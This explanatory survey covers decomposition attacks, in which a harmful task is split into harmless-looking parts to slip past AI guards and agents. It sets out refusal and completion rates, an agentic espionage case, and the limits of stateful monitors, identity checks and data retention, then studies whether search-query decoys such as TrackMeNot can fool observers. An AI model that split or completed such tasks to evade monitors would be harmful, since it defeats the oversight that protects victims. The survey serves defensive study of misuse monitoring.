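A user who splits a harmful task into parts can combine the answers and keep the detail that a generalized request would lose. Split tasks are also hard to filter, because ordinary users ask for the same parts.

In 2025, a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an espionage campaign against thirty targets, giving it the work in small pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*.

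### Why one request cannot settle the purpose

As with other dual-use requests, a filter that reads one part alone cannot tell an embezzler's request for last month's invoices from an accountant's request in the same words. On such requests, its recall equals its false positive rate. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a better classifier can't fix this. They built 91 harmful tasks that require 365 distinct pieces of functionality, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same functionality.

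A filter could still stop some split tasks by blocking such requests at random, since a task fails if one necessary part is missing. If a task has six parts, each sent once, and the filter blocks a share p of all requests of this kind, then

share of tasks stopped = 1 − (1 − p)⁶

Blocking 1% of the requests stops about 6% of the tasks, and blocking 10% stops 47%. To stop 90% of the tasks, the filter would have to block about 32% of the requests, including those from accountants.

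### How guards and agents handled the parts

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) used DecompBench to measure the problem. This benchmark has 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, code repositories, messaging and cloud storage in a test environment. Nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. Each task also comes in a version split into three to nine parts, six on average.

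Three guards (Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian) checked each part alone and labelled about 97% of them harmless. In a sample of 150 parts, human judgement matched the guards' labels 95% to 99% of the time. If the remaining 3% of labels fell at random, each guard would still flag at least one part in about a sixth of six-part tasks.

The researchers then gave seven agents both versions of every task. They cleared the conversation between parts, so an agent could not see the earlier ones. If an agent refused any part, they counted the whole split task as refused.

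| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88.3% to 96.4% | 5.5% to 16.6% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Fully completed, six agents | 2.8% at most | 42.7% to 68.3% |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six agents include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so strong refusal training did not prevent the drop. When agents failed to complete a split task, it was usually because they made a mistake operating the software. Refusals accounted for at most 32% of these failures. Better agents might therefore complete more of the tasks, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller models from the same companies, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking.

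The guards' 97% shouldn't be counted as errors, because "harmless" is usually the correct label for a part seen alone. The same instruction from an employee would be ordinary work. Karne's indirect requests were different because a single answer delivered the harmful content. Retraining fixed much of that problem, but a guard trained to flag the parts in DecompBench would mostly learn to flag office work. Judging each answer separately doesn't help much either, because each may be acceptable by itself.

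The benchmark favours this conclusion because its designers tried to make every part harmless in isolation. Parts of other tasks may look more suspicious. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) split difficult biology questions that safety-trained models refuse, and GPT-5 answered only 48% of the parts.

### Keeping a record for each user

To measure how much a single part reveals, the same researchers compared parts of questions that models refuse with parts of related questions that models answer. Llama Guard 3 told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. After training on a fifth of the parts, it reached 0.76. A single part can therefore carry a weak signal, and a stateful monitor tries to add up many such signals from one person.

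Their monitor works in four steps:

1. A guard scores each new prompt for harmfulness.
2. The monitor stores up to 30 of the user's prompts, keeping those with the highest scores.
3. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the stored ones, starting with the most suspicious, and judges whether the user is pursuing something harmful.
4. If it decides that the user is, the service denies that user's further requests.

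The researchers first tried storing the most recent prompts, but such a monitor loses a suspicious prompt once enough ordinary ones follow it. Storing the highest-scoring prompts keeps the evidence no matter how long the history gets.

They tested the monitor on simulated users with 10 to 400 prompts each. When Llama 3 70B judged each user's prompts together instead of one at a time, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the retrained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on a model that can reason about the prompts together. False alarms increased considerably for every model they tried when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's history.

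As with the guards that Karne tested, a high AUROC does not determine how many harmful users the monitor would catch at a tolerable false positive rate.

### Grouping requests across accounts

Keeping a record of each user's requests can expose a split task only if the parts come from one account. In 2026, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups requests by meaning across accounts instead.

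An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious the agent's current conversation is. The stateful monitor then converts the conversation's meaning into numbers and compares them with the average of each existing group. It adds the conversation to the closest group, or starts a new one if none is similar enough. Comparing the conversation with a limited number of groups takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation.

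Each group stores its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates. If the new conversation scores high on its own, or if several moderately suspicious ones have accumulated in its group, a language model reads the evidence together and decides whether to refuse the request. This last step is rare, so it adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

The team hid attacks on security exercises among harmless conversations, most of which came from coding agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

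| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping also helped the monitor catch attacks sooner. But the gains are modest, and a false positive rate of 1.47% means 14,700 refusals in every million harmless conversations. That rate is almost 30 times the share of production traffic that Anthropic's newer classifier flagged. Harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred on a real service, and the stateful monitor performed worse as they became rarer. Security professionals might also face a higher false positive rate, because their requests resemble the attacks more closely than general programming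 requests do.

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) report far fewer false alarms with a system that uses no account information. They trained a model to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even if their subjects differ. A second model, which they left unchanged, keeps the system from flagging people who merely share a topic. On harmful aims absent from its training data, the system had recall above 76% and a false positive rate below 0.2%.

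To avoid the kind of shortcut that Karne found, the researchers had the same three language models split both harmful and harmless tasks, so the style of the parts would not reveal the label. But the harmless tasks came from general collections of instructions. Few of them are likely to be requests for exactly what an attacker needs, unlike the 11,393 matched requests collected by Sun, Zhao and colleagues. That later work established a general limit: without reliable evidence of which requests belong together, histories cannot give strong protection with few false blocks.

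### When a flag comes in time

A monitor that recognizes a split task only after the last part is complete can record the harm but not prevent it. Stolen data, for example, can't be taken back. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore scores both whether a monitor raises a flag and when it first does so.

They define a harm window for each transcript. It opens at E, the message in which the agent first commits to doing anything harmful, and closes at O, the action that completes the harmful goal. A first flag at message t is timely if

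E ≤ t ≤ O

In one simulated data theft, a flag before message 25 would be too early, and one after message 68 would be too late.

The test included 582 harmful split tasks and 583 harmless ones, all of which a Google model, Gemma 4, had turned into full transcripts of an agent at work. The monitors could flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. These are results for four monitors that also ran on Gemma 4:

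| What the monitor judges | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current action, without history | 78% | 33% |
| The combined purpose of the tasks, with full history | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, with full history | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations that a first step extracts from the history | 93% | 50% |

Access to history raised recall by 15 to 17 percentage points. The monitor without history still caught most of the harmful transcripts, probably because it read the agent's actions, which can reveal harm that the user's separate requests do not. The timing figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test transcripts to choose the best threshold for each monitor. Setting thresholds in advance lowered the share of timely flags by about 12 percentage points on average.

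Almost all the badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues count these as failures because they interrupt an agent that has not yet done anything harmful. But in a sample of 21 early flags, only one came before any harmful content had appeared, so a provider trying to prevent an attack might welcome many of the others. The start of the window is also uncertain, because language models chose it, and two of them picked the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 transcripts checked. When the researchers also counted flags up to four messages before the window as timely, the share of timely flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

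The researchers also made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the underlying models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these. Such a flag might help a reviewer looking for repeated attempts, but it adds no protection in that conversation because the agent has already refused. Pramod and colleagues describe monitors as a form of surveillance and warn that a high AUROC score doesn't prove a monitor is ready for real traffic.

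### Verifying who is asking

If a provider can't tell from the requests alone which ones belong together, it needs other evidence. Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest linking identities reliably, making new ones harder or more expensive to create, or controlling how people use the answers. Providers now check identity for some sensitive work, mainly in cybersecurity.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company would extend trusted access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Trusted access lifts some blocks on dual-use security work, and the highest tiers get a more permissive model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who may use their most sensitive abilities. Applicants go through a government ID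 check. Since September 1, individual members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey makes it harder for someone else to take over a verified account.

If attackers are rarer among verified defenders than among the general public, the same request is less likely to be part of an attack when it comes from a verified defender, and the provider can reasonably allow more. But an ID check doesn't establish what someone will do with an answer. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* still requires most participants to let the company keep their data to check for misuse. Every tier also prohibits requests that state a malicious intent, so explicit wording still matters after verification.

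The drawback is unequal access. Anthropic's program has three tiers, and individuals can join only the lowest, which covers defensive work. The middle tier, for authorized attacks that test a system's security, is open only to organizations. A small testing firm without recognized accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide recent evidence of its work. Anthropic aims to review these applications within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. The top tier covers tests of systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each applicant for this tier together with the US government and sets no target time for the review.

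An independent researcher with a legitimate reason to test attacks may therefore face stricter filters than an employee of a large company who sends the same request. Anthropic also warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work by approved users.

### Reviewing accounts and retaining conversations

Account review needs less information in advance, because a provider can wait until an account's activity looks suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a business that builds products on OpenAI's models sends a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI can restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organization may lose access because of one person.

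These identifiers protect other customers, but they also make each person's requests easier to link. OpenAI acknowledges that the checks sometimes flag legitimate security research. Users can contact support if they need access back before the seven-day restriction ends.

To review many requests together, the provider also has to keep them. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has retained prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had promised no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this by saying that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests. By default, no employee can read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can read them for reasons such as an automated flag. A log that they can't alter records each access.

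The privacy risks are substantial even with those controls. A history long enough to reveal a split task can also reveal an ordinary user's business plans or health, as research on search engines has shown. Hackers and courts can also obtain stored conversations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes a court order that required OpenAI to preserve chat logs for a copyright case, including some that users had deleted. Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 under the retention rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, also declined to test the model because testing would have exposed its private questions.

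Both companies are trying to detect patterns without holding readable conversations themselves. Anthropic plans to let customers keep the data for 30 days in cloud storage they control, where automated systems would monitor it. OpenAI has previewed a system that would scan encrypted or customer-held data and report only the type of activity it found. In both designs, the provider's software would still have to read the conversations, and neither company had explained how this would work, according to the same article.

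Anthropic announced its change after businesses objected, Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers may use the Fable models with no retention until the new system is ready. Real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, but Anthropic has no stored conversations from them to search for a task split across many requests.

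## Search engines that pick out real queries among decoys

A record of someone's requests is good evidence of their purposes only if it contains requests they meant. People who use cover queries try to spoil that evidence by sending each real query in full while software on their computer sends decoys alongside it. Researchers have tested how well this works in web search, where the observer is the search engine.

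### How TrackMeNot makes its decoys

TrackMeNot is a free browser extension from 2006 that sends automatic searches in the background. Howe and Nissenbaum (2008), who created it, reported more than 350,000 downloads within two years. The extension only tries to stop the search engine from building an accurate profile of the person's interests, and the engine can still see which computer the queries came from. Howe and Nissenbaum also place it among software with ethical, political and expressive aims, so it is partly a protest against profiling.

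The extension starts with a list of phrases from news feeds. At intervals it picks one at random, sometimes cuts it down to its longest word or puts it in quotation marks, and sends it. When the user searches for something, the extension takes words from the results page and swaps them into its list. After a search for "restaurants in California", later decoys may mention California or restaurants. It also sends related queries in bursts, as people do, and clicks on some of the results.

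Much of this design came after early criticism. The first version drew its decoys from a fixed list of words, so an engine that had the list could identify any search containing another word as the user's.

### Sorting real queries from decoys

In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (2010), Peddinti and Saxena tested whether a search engine could separate real queries from TrackMeNot's decoys with ordinary tools. They chose 60 people with a wide range of search habits from the AOL logs. Each person's searches from March and April 2006 served as the history that an engine would already have before the person installed TrackMeNot. They then replayed the May searches over a month, with a separate copy of TrackMeNot running for each person, and collected the mixture of real and decoy queries.

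They also ran another copy of TrackMeNot for a week to collect 42,334 decoys. They then trained standard classifiers, on default settings, to tell these decoys from the queries in the person's history. The classifiers labelled each query in the mixture as real or decoy using only its words, because adding the date and time made the results worse.

On average, the classifiers identified 48.88% of a person's real queries and mistook 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. (The paper's breakdown by type of user implies an error rate nearer 0.08%, which is still very low.) This matters because decoys far outnumber real queries, just as harmless requests to a filter outnumber harmful ones. Peddinti and Saxena (2014), in *Web search query privacy*, use the example of 100 real queries among 100,000 others. A classifier that found half of the real queries and had an error rate of 0.02% would return 70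 queries, 50 of them real.

The average conceals an enormous spread. The classifiers identified every real query for some people and fewer than 10% for others. These are the averages for some of the groups:

| Group | People | Real queries identified |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest searches | 8 | 11.5% |
| Searched only on weekdays | 5 | 12.3% |
| All searches labelled sensitive | 6 | 39.0% |
| About ten hours between searches, on average | 5 | 71.9% |
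| Searched on weekdays and weekends | 5 | 99.9% |
| Searched only at weekends | 5 | 99.99% |

Ten people with almost no protection account for a third of the overall result. The average for the other 50 is about 39%. An average is therefore a poor guide to any one user's risk, and users have no easy way of knowing which group they resemble.

Peddinti and Saxena suggest that weekend searchers were exposed because any query sent on a weekday had to be a decoy. That can't explain this result, since the classifiers didn't use dates, and people who searched throughout the week were just as exposed. With five people in each group, the differences may more closely reflect what those particular people searched for.

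The 48.88% figure also takes the best result from three classifiers, and a real search engine wouldn't know in advance which one would do best. But it could use better classifiers and years of history instead of two months.

TrackMeNot's developers, Toubiana, Subramanian and Nissenbaum (2011), disputed the conclusion in *TrackMeNot*, pointing out that the classifiers had mistaken half of the real queries for decoys. Every copy in the test had also used the default news feeds, and the extension could not refresh its phrases from them because the browsers never restarted. The developers' redesigned version used more feeds and imitated the user's timing and typing.

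They tested the new version on eight unused Yahoo profiles, because Yahoo showed users the interests it had inferred about them. After about 180 automatic queries per profile, on topics the researchers had chosen, Yahoo listed an average of 44% of the categories under those topics. But only 20% of the interests it listed were related to those topics. In one case, country names from documents about government and the military led Yahoo to list travel as an interest. The decoys clearly changed the profiles, though not in a controlled way. The test doesn't show that decoys would hide anyone's real interests, because the profiles contained no real searches.

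### What gave users away

The user's own history was the most important signal. When Peddinti and Saxena trained the classifiers on a different person's searches, the classifiers identified none of the real queries of the three people they tested. They also tried software that grouped queries without labelled examples, but it put real queries and decoys in the same group.

Petit and colleagues (2016), in *SimAttack*, measured how much the amount of history matters. Their method compares each new query with all of the user's old ones. For each pair, it calculates

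similarity = 2 × words in common / (words in the new query + words in the old query)

"Leeds parking permit" and "parking fines Leeds" share two words, so their similarity is 4/6, or about 0.67. The method combines these similarities into one score, giving the most weight to the closest matches, and treats a query as real if the score is high enough.

The researchers tried it on 100 very active AOL users. Given two-thirds of each person's searches as history, the observer identified 36.8% of the remaining real queries. With only a twentieth of that history, the observer identified 12.6%.

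This method works because people return to the same topics, often in the same words, so it reveals habits much better than new interests. A query that shares no words with the person's earlier searches gets a score of zero. In a related test on searches sent anonymously, such queries made up about three-quarters of those that SimAttack failed to link to their senders. Someone who has just learned that they have Parkinson's disease may never have typed the word before, so their first search about it would be among the hardest to identify.

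An observer that compares meanings instead of words could probably do better, since it might connect "Parkinson's" with last month's searches about a trembling hand. De Faveri and colleagues' simulated search engine compared meanings this way, but it did so to reconstruct a hidden query, not to pick out a real query among decoys.

TrackMeNot's other weakness was that, by default, it drew its decoys from four news feeds that a search engine could also read. When Petit and colleagues let the observing engine generate its own decoys from the same feeds, it identified 45.3% of the real queries instead of 36.8%. The share of flagged queries that were real rose from 62.4% to 87.1%. Users could remove this advantage by choosing other feeds, but they would have to find feeds that cover all their changing interests.

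Both tests may exaggerate this weakness because they mixed searches from 2006 with decoys from later news. A decoy about a politician or product that nobody had heard of in 2006 would be easy to spot. Petit and colleagues checked for this and found that 85.6% of the words in their decoys also appeared in the AOL logs.

Sending more decoys gave only limited extra protection. For one user, Peddinti and Saxena varied the rate up to ten decoys a minute, and their most consistent classifier identified 56.25% of the real queries at every rate. Petit and colleagues also found that the number of decoys did not affect the share of real queries that SimAttack identified. SimAttack scores each query using the user's history, so extra decoys do not change a real query's score, but they create more chances to mistake a decoy for a real query. At one decoy an hour, nearly every query that SimAttack flagged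 was real, compared with 62.4% at 60 an hour.

### Other ways to hide a query in a crowd

GooPIR, another privacy tool, sends the real query and its decoys together as a single search, joined by "OR". Each decoy has as many words as the real query, and its words are about as common. An observer who knew nothing about the user could only guess which query was real. SimAttack used the user's history to select the query most similar to past searches, and selected none if none was similar. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages that Petit and colleagues report.

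| Decoys per query | Correct by pure guessing | SimAttack chose the real query | Chose a decoy | Made no choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60.2% | 8.4% | 31.4% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 50.6% | 29.2% | 20.2% |

With one decoy per real query, SimAttack identified 60.2% of the real queries, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It often made no choice, but when it did choose, it was right about 88% of the time. With seven decoys, guessing would find one in eight real queries, yet SimAttack still found half. It could do this because the decoys were plausible searches in general but not for that particular user.

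Other people's real searches hide a person's queries better than decoys do. Tor, an anonymizing network, passes each query through several computers so that the search engine can't see where it came from. The engine must then work out which of many users sent it. *On the effectiveness of Anonymizing Networks for Web Search Privacy* (Peddinti and Saxena, 2011) simulated this with another 60 AOL users. Its classifier identified 25.95% of a person's queries among those of 99 others, and 18.95% among those of 999 others. For a few people, it identified between 80% and 98% even among the queries of 999 others.

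Rare words probably identified these people. A search for "j c penney catalog" pointed to one user in a group of 100, because that person had used those words before and few others had. In a group of 300, enough other people had searched for the same shop to hide that user. Petit and colleagues saw a similar effect with SimAttack, which linked 36.7% of anonymous queries to the right person among 100 users but only 11.9% among 15,000, although the larger group also included less active people, who had revealed less about themselves.

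Combining anonymity with decoys protected users better than either did alone. When Petit and colleagues sent both the real queries and TrackMeNot's decoys anonymously, and the observer didn't know which feeds the decoys came from, SimAttack identified 20.5% of the real queries and their senders.

Balsa, Troncoso and Diaz (2012), in *OB-PWS*, analysed six systems that use decoys, including TrackMeNot and GooPIR, and found weaknesses in the design of every one. Some of their attacks filter out the decoys. Others use knowledge of how a tool distorts a profile to undo the distortion, without identifying a single real query. Suppose that half of the queries in someone's record are decoys, spread evenly over ten topics. Decoys on each topic then make up 5% of the record. If 35% of the record is about health, real health searches make up 30% of the record. Since only half of the record is real,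 60% of the person's real searches are about health.

### Three things that decoys should hide

A tool that defeats one set of classifiers may still fail against a better method developed later. If the engine still has the old queries, the new method can expose searches made years earlier. Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues (2023), in *Web Privacy*, therefore asked what decoys could achieve against the best possible observer.

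In their model, the user's software sends a block of N different queries, one of which is real. The observer knows how the software works and what this user tends to search for, and has unlimited computing power, but can only watch. Houssiau and colleagues set three requirements, each of which they express as the highest chance of success that any observer could have:

- **Indistinguishability:** the real query should be hard to pick out from the block.
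- **Coverage:** the topic of the real query should be hard to guess.
- **Imprecision:** the real query should be hard to pick out even for an observer who already knows its topic.

Their example is someone who searches for "Hiking in Sardinia". If the decoys are nonsense, the real query is obvious. If they are the same query with small spelling changes, an observer may not know which version the user typed, but can see that the person wants to hike in Sardinia. Decoys on unrelated subjects would hide that. But if the observer later learns that the person was planning a trip in Europe, only one query in the block fits. To protect against this, the block needs several plausible searches about European travel.

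An observer who guesses at random among N queries picks the real one with probability 1/N, so no tool can do better than that on the first requirement. The other two requirements are at least as hard to meet, because anyone who can identify the query also knows its topic, and extra information about the topic can't make the query harder to find. GooPIR fell far short of the 1/N limit. With seven decoys, random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, but SimAttack succeeded 50.6% of the time.

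### Why decoys cannot hide everything at once

Even perfect decoys face a tradeoff between hiding the topic and hiding the query from someone who knows the topic. Suppose that all N queries in a block are equally likely to be real, and that they fall into topics of m queries each. An observer who guesses a topic is right with probability m/N. An observer who already knows the topic has m queries to choose from, and picks the right one with probability 1/m. Multiplying the two gives

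m/N × 1/m = 1/N

Making one of these probabilities smaller makes the other larger. A block of 16 queries could look like this:

| Arrangement of the 16 queries | Chance of guessing the topic | Chance of finding the query once the topic is known |
|---|---|---|
| 16 topics, one query each | 1/16 | 1 |
| 4 topics, four queries each | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 topic, 16 queries | 1 | 1/16 |

Houssiau and colleagues prove that the product is at least 1/N for every arrangement, including uneven ones. They assume that the decoys are perfectly plausible and that the topic the observer learns is at least as specific as the one the user wants to hide.

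The software can lower both chances only by sending more queries. To keep both at 10%, it must send at least 100 queries for each real one, and to keep both at 1%, at least 10,000.

Real tools would need even more. Houssiau and colleagues built a decoy generator for an artificial world where a million points on a square stood for queries and nearby points had similar meanings. Even there, its results fell well short of the theoretical limit. The model also covers only one search at a time. Real users send several related queries in a row and click on the results they want, which gives the observer more information.

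These limits apply to an observer who knows a great deal about the user, and many real observers know less. Houssiau and colleagues defend the strict standard because people rely on these tools. They reject the argument that TrackMeNot is mainly a protest, since its website tells users that the tool makes accurate profiling much harder. They think this claim gives users a false sense of security.

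### Profiling people and blocking them

A search engine can make many mistakes and still build a useful profile. If it correctly identifies half of someone's real searches, it may learn their home town, illnesses and favourite shops, and the searches it misses will often concern the same things. For a safety filter, each miss matters separately, because answering even one harmful request might cause harm.

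Decoys do little against an AI guard that checks each request separately, because the guard only has to recognize a harmful request, whether a person or a program wrote it. They matter more against a monitor that tracks users over time, because they add misleading material to the record.

Such a monitor might not have the history these tests needed. Peddinti and Saxena's classifiers and SimAttack both relied on searches from before the user installed TrackMeNot. A new account has no such record, and someone who uses decoys from the first day never creates one. The decoys might still fail, because other attacks on TrackMeNot used different clues, including the capitalization of the queries, as Houssiau and colleagues note. History also shows what a person normally searches for, but a harmful request may be the first of its kind. A provider could instead look for requests that don't fit a user's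 past, but a new job, hobby or diagnosis would produce those too.

The consequences of mistaking a decoy for a real query also depend on the observer. When SimAttack ran without information about the feeds, more than a third of the queries it flagged as real were decoys. At that error rate, an advertiser would show some people irrelevant advertisements, while a provider that closed accounts would punish some people for queries their software had sent. TrackMeNot's critics warned early on that it might send alarming queries, for example about bombings, if such words appeared in its news feeds.

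Toubiana and colleagues designed the later version of TrackMeNot around this difference. They accepted that an engine could put up with some noise in a profile, but argued that someone who accuses a user of making a particular search cannot. If no one can tell decoys from real queries, then

chance that a query is a decoy = chance that the person uses decoys × share of decoys among such a person's queries

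If an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone uses TrackMeNot, and that half of a TrackMeNot user's queries are decoys, then any given query from that person has a 10% chance of being a decoy. This doubt would also protect people who had never installed the extension, as long as the observer couldn't tell who had. But the calculation fails if the observer can tell decoys from real queries, as SimAttack partly could.

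How much this doubt matters to an AI provider depends on what the provider does when a request is flagged. Refusing to answer a harmful decoy does the user no harm, because nobody wanted the answer. Banning the account or reporting its owner to the police requires much better evidence that the person meant to send the request.
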